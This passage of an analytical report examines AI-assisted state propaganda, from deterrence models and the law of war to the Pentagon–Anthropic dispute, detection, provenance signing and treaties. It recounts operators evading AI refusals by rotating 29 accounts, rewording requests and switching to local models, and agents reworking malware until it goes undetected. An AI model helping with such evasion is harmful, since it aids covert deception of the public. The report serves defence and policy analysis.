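Retaliation deters a violation only if the opponent can tell who committed it. A side also gains nothing from obeying if the opponent would retaliate anyway. Breaking a rule is therefore unprofitable only if:

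*(chance of retaliation after breaking the rule − chance of retaliation after keeping it) × loss from retaliation > gain from breaking the rule*

Suppose that a side gains 4 points by breaking a rule and loses 10 if its opponent retaliates. An army that shells a hospital might face retaliation 90% of the time, compared with 5% if it keeps the rule. Shelling the hospital then adds 8.5 points to its expected loss, which is more than the 4 it gains. If a state instead spreads a lie through fake accounts, its opponent might blame it and retaliate 50% of the time, compared with 30% when someone else spread the lie. Lying then adds only 2 points to the state's expected loss, which is less than the 4 it gains.

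Individual soldiers can also break the rules without orders, which Morrow describes as noise in the system. Influence operations probably have more of this noise, because contractors, influencers and volunteers spread falsehoods that governments may not have requested. An opponent that retaliates against every false post could punish a government that has kept its word.

### Permitted ruses and forbidden perfidy

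Military ethics has never banned all deception. Article 37 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, forbids killing, injuring or capturing an opponent by perfidy. Perfidy means getting opponents to believe that the law of war protects them, or obliges them to protect someone else, with the intention of betraying that belief. Soldiers commit it if they raise a white flag and then open fire, or if they fake wounds or pose as civilians or UN staff in order to attack.

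The same article permits ruses such as camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. Before the Normandy landings in 1944, the Allies used dummy equipment and false radio traffic to persuade Germany that the main invasion would come near Calais. The rules of war at the time allowed this large-scale deception, as Article 37 does now.

Whether a deception is perfidious depends on the kind of trust it abuses. If soldiers learn that white flags are often fake, they will shoot people who are really trying to surrender. A false radio order that sends an enemy battalion to the wrong town does no such damage, because nobody is legally obliged to trust the enemy's radio.

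The distinction between ruses and perfidy applies to text written by AI. A forged order to an enemy battalion would normally be a ruse. A forged Red Cross message that lured wounded fighters to a clinic so that soldiers could capture them would be perfidy. Spreading a rumour through a fake local resident is usually not perfidy, because nobody uses the false civilian identity to kill, injure or capture anyone. Other laws may still forbid it.

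A model that refuses every deception is stricter than the law of war, which permits fake radio traffic. It would refuse an officer who asked for a lawful script of such traffic. Anthropic's honesty rules do not go that far, because a script written at a user's request does not count as a lie. The contract or Anthropic's rules about harm could still stop Claude from writing it.

Article 37 gives much less support to deceiving the public. It concerns opponents in an armed conflict, whereas most influence operations target civilians, often in peacetime. The Filipinos who read the Pentagon's posts about Chinese vaccines were not enemy soldiers, and their country was an American ally. The rule that lets generals use decoys does not justify a campaign like that.

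A developer that finds a total ban on deception too strict for military customers could still use the reasoning behind the perfidy ban. The developer could let a model help mislead an enemy commander, but never let it fake an evacuation warning, a ceasefire offer or a medical notice. Lives depend on people being able to believe such messages, whichever side sends them.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

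The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department concerned who may set limits on military AI. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Claude in 2024. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which summarises the later court opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still barred them from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

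Neither prohibition concerned propaganda, deception or influence operations abroad. The surveillance limit could affect counter-propaganda indirectly if the military wanted Claude to search Americans' posts for foreign accounts, but the two sides were not publicly arguing about that.

In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, a label previously reserved for foreign companies, according to Asia Times (2026). The Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

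The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It also feared losing access to Claude at a critical moment. Its memorandum cited Anthropic's ability to change the model and an episode in which an executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. A Pentagon spokesman, quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*, said the department had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement.

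Anthropic warned that AI could undermine democracy and was not yet reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons. It denied having a "kill switch" and suggested that the episode with the contractor was a misunderstanding.

If the Pentagon did not want to do what the contract prohibited, the two limits had little practical effect. In its published arguments, the Pentagon did not identify any operation that had failed because of them. According to Asia Times, the United States struck Iran hours after Trump's order, reportedly using Anthropic's software to help plan the attack. The dispute is therefore better evidence about who wanted control than about whether restraint weakens an army.

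OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. According to Asia Times, the key difference appeared to be that OpenAI accepted "all lawful uses" without naming its own ethical limits. That term would seem to cover lawful influence operations abroad. But if the Pentagon asked for a legal but manipulative campaign, OpenAI might have to choose between its contract and its published red line against targeted or large-scale manipulation.

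A company that kept its limits quickly lost a customer to one that apparently accepted fewer, which supports part of the argument that competition drives out restraint. But the customer also used a legal power to exclude the first company, which put more pressure on other developers than ordinary competition would have.

Courts have since reached different conclusions about two separate designations:

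- In August, a federal judge in California set aside one of them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) called the evidence behind the government's actions "slim". Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that the judge found "unlawful retaliation".
- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a broader 2018 law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law covers anyone who might manipulate a product so that it stops working for the government, whatever the motive.

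The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought Congress had meant sabotage, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) expects the full court to take it, because it has reversed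 three major pro-executive rulings since 2018.

### How far the comparison with propaganda carries

Restraint helped armies in Iraq and Vietnam partly because civilians could see who had harmed them. An Iraqi whose neighbour died at an American checkpoint knew whom to blame and could respond by keeping quiet about a roadside bomb. Someone who believes a false post from a covert persona may never learn that it was false or who wrote it.

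Condra and Shapiro's data include a partial test of this difference. They separately counted killings for which press reports identified no clear perpetrator, including many in which the body was left by the roadside. Insurgent attacks fell by nearly as much per death after these killings as after those that reports attributed to insurgents, so anonymity may not have protected the killers from a backlash. But residents often know more than journalists about who is killing people in their district, and people reading posts from strangers lack that local knowledge. Condra and Shapiro also point out that attacks may have fallen because insurgents were murdering civilians instead of attacking troops.

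People may not blame the culprit even when they can see who it is. If Lyall's explanation is right, Chechen villagers knew that Russians had fired the shells but still blamed the insurgents. Similarly, some people who spread the Bondi Junction accusation blamed the mainstream media instead of the accounts that started it.

The Chechen result is also a poor argument for lying. Shelling can suppress an insurgency because people fear the next shell, even if they haven't changed their minds, but a false news story cannot frighten people into believing it. The nearest online equivalent to shelling is harassment, in which accounts threaten critics until they stop posting. A government could do this while keeping to a strict rule against lying, so the relevant constraint is a ban on intimidation.

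The comparison therefore works best for messages a government issues under its own name and worst for covert personas. A defender can narrow that gap by exposing who is behind a campaign and whom it has hurt. In *Civilians hold both sides accountable for civilian casualties*, a later summary of their work, Condra and Shapiro (2014) write that publicising the harm insurgents do to the people they claim to represent can reduce support for the insurgents. In follow-up research, they found that support for violent groups could fall when people just learned that their country suffered more violence than its neighbours.

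## Defences and agreements that could offset the handicap

To expose a covert campaign, someone must first find it and trace who runs it. Computer security experts face the same problem with hackers, and have argued for decades about whether it favours attackers or defenders. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, lists nine advantages that researchers have attributed to defenders and nine to attackers. Lohn expects AI to strengthen some and weaken others, and does not conclude that either side gains overall.

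### Advantages that defenders lose outside a computer network

Most of the defenders' nine advantages are weaker in a contest for public belief.

| Defenders' advantage in a computer network | In a contest for public belief |
|---|---|
| They design the terrain | Mostly lost, because private platforms design it |
| They can limit the damage in advance | Partly kept; paper ballots, for example, let officials recount a disputed vote |
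| They can watch their own network | Mostly lost, because governments may not read citizens' private messages |
| They can run bigger AI models than an intruder can | Lost |
| Attackers must get past every defence | Mostly lost, because a story that one platform removes can spread on another |
| They outnumber attackers and share what they learn | Partly kept |
| Attacks take time | Kept for building personas, lost for a lie about breaking news |
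| Attacks risk retaliation | Weak when nobody can name the attacker |
| Attackers lack legitimacy | Weak, because arguing for an opinion is legal |

Defenders have an advantage in computing power against network intruders, but not against propagandists. An intruder in a company's network has to run their AI on the victim's machines or exchange data with a remote server, and either can trigger an alarm. A propagandist never enters the defender's machines, so they can run any model on their own computers.

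Sharing warnings also works less well against false stories than against computer viruses. An antivirus company can send a new virus's signature to every customer without infecting anyone, but a government that warns the whole public about a false story has to repeat the story.

Attackers keep nearly all their advantages. They still choose the target, timing and aim, and can easily find their audience. Defenders still face more bureaucracy and suffer more from their own mistakes. Shared weaknesses also remain, because many chatbots search the same web pages and a single television channel can spread a false accusation to a whole country.

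The exception is that a hacker who gets in once may steal everything. Convincing one voter of a lie changes almost nothing, so propagandists usually have to persuade many people, unless they are aiming at a few diplomats or need only a few weeks of confusion.

### AI companies that see a campaign being built

AI companies can watch for attackers inside their own services. Anthropic trains its systems to detect signs of people planning a campaign, choosing targets and writing material. Operators also tell chatbots things that their published posts do not reveal. Iranian propagandists hid their location with foreign phone numbers and VPNs, yet repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation. This kind of monitoring is much less of a threat to an openly run press office, because it is not hiding its identity.

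Nobody has measured how many campaigns such monitoring prevents. Anthropic banned the French agency LKM early, but the agency's fake news sites might never have found many readers anyway. Monitoring can also miss campaigns. Anthropic found the Russian radio operation in the Central African Republic only after a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner.

Banned or blocked users often try again. One operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts while producing at least 300 false news stories. When Claude refused requests from the Istanbul firm targeting Malaysian voters, the firm negotiated milder wording and kept building.

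OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a campaign that went ahead without ChatGPT, which had refused to help plan it. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. The plan included complaints to politicians from fake foreign residents. At the end of the month, the user asked ChatGPT to polish a progress report on what was clearly the same operation. The wider programme ran DeepSeek and Qwen locally.

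The refusal therefore delayed the operation by two weeks at most. But the progress report included a hashtag, which led OpenAI's investigators to the campaign's posts. Its YouTube videos had single-digit views, and its most viewed meme on the art site Pixiv had 108. By the operator's own count, platforms had removed almost 200 of its accounts within days, which probably hurt the campaign more than ChatGPT's refusal did.

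### Sharing findings between companies

AI companies can see who wrote a post, and platforms can see who spread it. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts by a Russian network received tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch received almost none, seemingly because the accounts that posted them differed in popularity. A platform may therefore achieve more by removing a popular account than an AI company does by blocking the text, but the platform may need the AI company's evidence to identify the account.

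Anthropic gave other companies the web addresses and account names of the French agency's network, along with a technical identifier that tied the sites to one operator. Suppose an AI company, a platform and a web host each have a 20% chance of noticing a campaign. If they share everything and their chances are independent, at least one will notice it 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), and all three can then act. None of the published cases measures the real gain from sharing, which is probably smaller because companies that look for the same clues tend to miss the same campaigns.

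A list of fake sites is useful only until the operator buys new addresses. Anthropic found that Russian hackers used AI agents to check whether security products detected their malware and, if so, to rebuild it until the products no longer did. A propagandist could have agents replace blocked sites and accounts in the same way.

Attackers can also turn complaint systems against innocent people. Chinese operators claimed to have provoked the dissident Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. OpenAI could not confirm the complaints, but X had restricted his account by late November 2025. This tactic would be more effective if companies acted on each other's accusations without checking the evidence.

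### Signed records of a file's origin

Instead of looking for fakes, defenders can make genuine material easier to recognise. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021, publishes a standard for doing this. It works in three steps:

1. A camera or editing program calculates a short code from the contents of a file.
2. It signs the code with a secret key that belongs to the maker or publisher.
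3. Anyone can use a matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

Such records mainly help speakers who are willing to be identified, and they do not prove that a file's caption is true. The people who accused the student in the Bondi Junction case could have attached their accusation to a validly signed copy of his LinkedIn page.

In *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (2023), Feng and colleagues tested how 595 people in the United States and Britain judged media when they could see a file's history. The history often made people trust deceptive media less, particularly when it showed that someone had combined several images. But when the history was incomplete or invalid, some participants also disbelieved honest media.

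Attackers can remove a record by taking a screenshot. How suspicious a missing record should make people depends on how many honest files have one. Suppose half of the clips about a war are genuine, no fakes are signed, and a share *s* of the genuine clips are signed. Then:

*chance that an unsigned clip is genuine = (1 − s) ÷ (2 − s)*

An unsigned clip has a 47% chance of being genuine if publishers sign 10% of genuine clips, but only a 9% chance if they sign 90%. Widespread signing would expose many fakes, but it would also cast doubt on someone who films a real atrocity with an old phone.

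Platforms also have to show people the proof of identity. Chinese operators claimed to have made dozens of copies of Hui Bo's account. His real account had a blue checkmark, but when OpenAI's investigators searched X for his name, they found only imitations among the top results.

### Warning people before the lie arrives

Advance warning, or prebunking, tries to prepare people for a false claim or a manipulative technique before they encounter it. Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media*. In the largest experiment, they showed short videos about manipulation techniques as YouTube advertisements. More than 22,000 users then answered a test question. Within a day of seeing a video, people were about 5% better at recognising the technique than people who had not seen one.

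The gain per person is small, but advertisements can reach millions of people cheaply. The test measured whether people recognised a technique, not whether they believed or shared fewer lies. General warnings can also make people doubt genuine evidence, as Clark and Lewandowsky found with deepfakes.

A warning about a specific claim avoids some of that damage, but the defender has to know what the opponent will say. Lohn imagines a defender who has dealt with a million methods of attack, facing a weaker attacker who has found only a thousand. The attacker can still succeed if one of the thousand is missing from the defender's list. Invented stories are even harder to list in advance than software flaws, so specific warnings usually require secret intelligence, as with the American reports in 2022 about Russia's planned film.

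Deceivers can issue advance warnings too. In March 2018, Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, claimed that Syrian rebels were preparing to stage a chemical attack. The following month, chlorine killed 43 people in the Syrian town of Douma. In 2023, international inspectors found reasonable grounds to believe that a government helicopter had dropped it. Anyone who had believed Gerasimov's warning already had a reason to dismiss the attack as staged.

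### Covering subjects that propagandists have to themselves

Defenders can publish reliable coverage to fill the data voids that leave chatbots with only propaganda to cite. The Global Disinformation Index reports that 60% of searches now end without a click, so a lot of people probably see only the AI-written summary.

No one has published a good measurement of how much new coverage helps. Blocking propaganda sites did not clearly help in the Index's test, but one of Mistral's answers suggests that reliable coverage might. When asked whether Russia had taken Volnoye, Mistral replied that there was no evidence, because the Institute for the Study of War had not mentioned the village among recently captured settlements.

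A complete, regularly updated list can refute many false claims at once, so nobody has to write a separate article debunking each invented battle. This works only if the chatbot consults the list, and attackers can switch to subjects that have no complete list, such as a politician's private life.

If a ministry fills a gap under its own name, chatbots can weigh its account against others, but if it publishes through a fake local newspaper, they have another hidden interest to detect.

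### When an agreement can hold

Two governments could also agree to stop running deceptive campaigns against each other. Researchers can use a simple game to study whether such an agreement lasts. In each round, both sides choose between restraint and secret cheating.

| | Opponent shows restraint | Opponent cheats |
|---|---|---|
| You show restraint | 3 | 0 |
| You cheat | 5 | 1 |

The numbers are your payoffs in one round. If either side detects cheating, both cheat in every later round. Neither side could then gain by returning to restraint on its own, because it would get 0 instead of 1.

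Cheating on a partner who shows restraint gains 2 points at once (5 − 3). If the partner detects it, the cheat loses 2 points in every later round (3 − 1). Let *d* be the value of the next round relative to the present one, and *p* the chance that the partner detects each act of cheating. The later losses add up to:

*2d + 2d² + 2d³ + … = 2d ÷ (1 − d)*

Restraint holds if *p* times that loss is at least as large as the 2-point gain, which simplifies to:

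*p ≥ (1 − d) ÷ d*

When *d*, the value a government places on the next round relative to the current one, is 0.9, a detection chance of at least 0.11 is enough to prevent cheating. When *d* is 0.6, the chance must be at least 0.67. Below 0.5, even certain detection cannot prevent cheating. A government that expects to deal with its rival for decades may value the next round at 0.9, while one that could lose power next month may value it much less. These agreements are therefore most likely to fail just before elections and wars.

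A smaller gain from cheating also lowers the risk of detection needed to deter it. If the payoff for cheating alone were 3.5 instead of 5, the threshold at *d* = 0.9 would fall from 0.11 to 0.03. A government with the facts on its side may have only a small gain from cheating, since permission to lie made AI only slightly more persuasive when it argued for the truth. A government that depends on false claims has more to gain, so it needs a greater risk of detection to keep its word.

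Permanently ending restraint is also an unusually harsh penalty. If both sides returned to restraint after five rounds of mutual cheating, the required chance of detection at *d* = 0.9 would rise to 0.27.

### Why hidden authorship is the main obstacle

An arms inspector who finds a missile in a silo usually knows which country owns it. Someone who finds a fake account still has to discover who runs it. The detection chance in the game is therefore a product:

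*p = chance of noticing the campaign × chance of tracing it to the government behind it*

If investigators notice half of all campaigns and trace a fifth of those, *p* is 0.10. Restraint then fails even if *d* is 0.9.

False accusations create a second problem. Suppose that in each round there is a chance *q* that the agreement collapses although both sides have kept it, for instance because activists posted something that looked like a state campaign. If *p* is now the chance that it collapses when one side cheats, the condition becomes:

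*p ≥ (1 − d) ÷ d + 2q*

The chance of accidental collapse, *q*, appears twice because honest governments also risk punishment and because an agreement likely to collapse by accident is less worth protecting. At *d* = 0.9, a 5% chance of accidental collapse raises the threshold from 0.11 to 0.21, and a 30% chance raises it to 0.71.

Governments can also agree on heavier penalties or link restraint to trade, but no penalty works if they do not know whom to punish. Published investigations often do not name a government. OpenAI traced the fake Burke Institute to users in Russia, but did not establish who employed them or how they were connected to the institute's apparent representatives in Israel. Anthropic never learned who had paid the French agency. Even participants may not know who is in charge, as with the Latin American researchers in the Dark Clark campaign.

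Lohn thinks AI could make attackers easier to trace, by combining evidence from many sources, or harder to trace, by removing the signs that human operators leave. One article on the Burke Institute's website mentioned Germany's "Svetofor coalition", evidently meaning the government nicknamed the "traffic light" coalition. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and several other Slavic languages. The operators had asked ChatGPT to hide signs of their Russian origin in their social media posts but had not used it to write the website's articles. If they had, they might not have left that clue.

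### Whom the existing rules bind

A useful agreement would need to cover the governments most tempted to cheat and give others a way to detect cheating. None of the main rules and proposals does both yet.

| Rules | Whom they bind | How others find a breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers' rules | Each company's own users | Company monitoring and outside tips |
| EU AI Act | AI providers and professional users with a connection to the EU, except for purely military, defence or national security uses | National authorities, helped by marks in AI output |
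| International law on propaganda | States that accept the treaties, and all states for a few general rules | Mostly accusations by other states |
| Manchester Compact (proposed) | Nobody yet | Disclosure and independent checks, if governments agree to them |

**AI developers.** OpenAI and Anthropic both ban covert influence operations, but neither can enforce its rules on a rival's model. Their closest thing to a joint commitment is a voluntary accord they signed with 18 other technology companies at the Munich Security Conference in February 2024, agreeing to work against deceptive AI content in that year's elections. The accord set no penalties, and the developers of DeepSeek and Qwen did not sign it.

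Some developers make their safety commitments conditional on what competitors do. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company may consider releasing a riskier model if rivals have already deployed unsafe ones. EU officials told companies in July that they could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with proper evidence. The clauses concern dangerous capabilities, not propaganda, but they show how one company's unsafe release can lead another to relax its own limits.

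**The EU AI Act.** Its relevant provisions took effect in stages:

- In February 2025, the ban on harmful AI-based manipulation and deception took effect, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*.
- On 2 August 2026, AI providers had to start telling people when they were talking to an AI. Professional users had to start labelling deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. New AI systems also had to start adding marks to their output that software can read.
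- On 2 December 2026, the marking duty reached older systems too, as Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, explains.

*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (European Commission, 2026) announces a voluntary code that gives companies practical steps for meeting the marking and labelling duties.

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), the Act requires a foreign organisation to label its deepfakes if it foresees their use in the EU, which can include posting them on the open internet. The guidelines are not binding, and European officials would struggle to collect a fine from an agency in Moscow. A platform that only carries other people's material has no labelling duty under the Act, though the Commission encourages platforms to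 preserve existing marks.

The exemptions leave propagandists some room. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that AI-written text needs no label if a qualified person has reviewed its substance and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing it. Deepfakes get no such exemption, but a propaganda outlet with a real editor could use it for text. A fake newsroom with invented journalists would find that harder, since an invented person cannot take legal responsibility.

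Private conversations are another gap. The duty to disclose an AI applies only when the AI itself communicates with someone, so an operator who copies each reply into Telegram by hand would seem to avoid it. The labelling rule covers only published text. The AI provider would still have to mark the output, but the recipient would probably never check for a mark.

Authorities also have to discover that a text came from an AI before they can punish anyone for not labelling it. Marks that identify AI text help when the author used a commercial model and left them intact. Neither marks nor labels reveal which government ordered the text, so they do little to solve hidden authorship.

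The ban on manipulation carries higher fines than the labelling rules, up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. But it is harder to apply, because officials have to show that the manipulation caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm.

**International law on propaganda.** States have tried before to ban lies broadcast across borders. A 1936 League of Nations convention required the states that joined it to stop broadcasts that could damage international understanding if the broadcaster knew, or should have known, that they were false. Germany, Italy and Japan never joined, and Britain and France withdrew in the 1980s.

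A 1953 convention gave states a right of correction. A state that objects to a false news report can send its own version to the governments of countries where the report appeared, and those governments must pass it to the press within five days. Fewer than 20 states have joined, and five days would be too slow for rumours like the one about the Bondi Junction attack.

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires its parties, which include most states, to prohibit propaganda for war. The United States and several other democracies entered reservations to protect free speech, and the rule does not cover most lies about vaccines or politicians. International law also bars states from intervening in each other's internal affairs, but in 1986 the International Court of Justice treated coercion as the core of that offence, and lying to voters is hard to describe as coercing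 their government.

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact, an international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* that Britain will pursue it during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

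The G20 proposal does not address propaganda. It is relevant here mainly because the G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, though not Iran. If governments defined "incidents" to include covert influence campaigns, companies might have to disclose them, which would make detection more likely. But governments that run such campaigns would have a reason to oppose that definition, or to exempt national security as the EU did.

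### Models that no agreement can switch off

The strongest objection to all these rules is that no company can watch a state that uses open-weight models. Suppose AI companies can identify the government behind 30% of the campaigns that use their models, and nobody else can identify any. A government that runs 60% of its campaigns on the companies' models faces an 18% chance of detection per campaign, which is enough to deter cheating when *d* is 0.9. If it cuts that share to 20%, the chance falls to 6%, which is too low to deter it, and if it stops using those models, the chance falls to zero.

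Governments can still make mistakes that expose their operations. The Chinese official's colleagues used local models, but the official pasted their progress reports into ChatGPT. GoLaxy's internal papers also leaked. Platforms can detect fake accounts no matter which model wrote their posts. An agreement would have to rely on this kind of evidence, and a careful government could leave less of it.

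The best reply is that states rarely run campaigns alone. Lohn notes that attackers usually try to stay hidden, but those who sell their services have to let customers find them. The same applies to propaganda contractors such as the Istanbul firm, which sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator. A firm with a name, a bank account and ordinary clients has more to lose from exposure than an intelligence service does.

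EU law can also apply to some contractors that use open-weight models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's generative AI system and puts it into service under its own name becomes a provider. A French agency that retrained Qwen for a propaganda campaign might therefore have to mark the output as well as label it.

The fines may not deter a small agency, however. Breaking the labelling and marking rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, but for small and medium-sized companies the lower figure is the limit. An agency with a turnover of €5 million would pay at most €150,000. If it expected a one-in-ten chance of being caught, the expected fine would be €15,000. By comparison, a proposal from the Russian Rybar network for influence work in Africa had an estimated annual budget of up to $600,000. Losing bank accounts, advertising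 services and respectable clients would probably deter such an agency more.

Sanctions have had mixed results. In July 2023, the EU sanctioned two Russian companies, Social Design Agency and Structura, over a campaign that copied the websites of European newspapers. The United States followed in March 2024. The campaign was still active that September, when the US Justice Department seized 32 of its web addresses. Both companies worked for the Russian government, so losing access to Western customers did them relatively little harm.

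Platforms have more to lose in the EU, where the Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to assess and reduce risks to elections and public debate, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million under the Act, partly because users could buy the blue checkmark that suggested X had verified them. A platform that makes fake identities harder to maintain hinders even campaigns that use open-weight models, because their operators still need accounts that people will follow.
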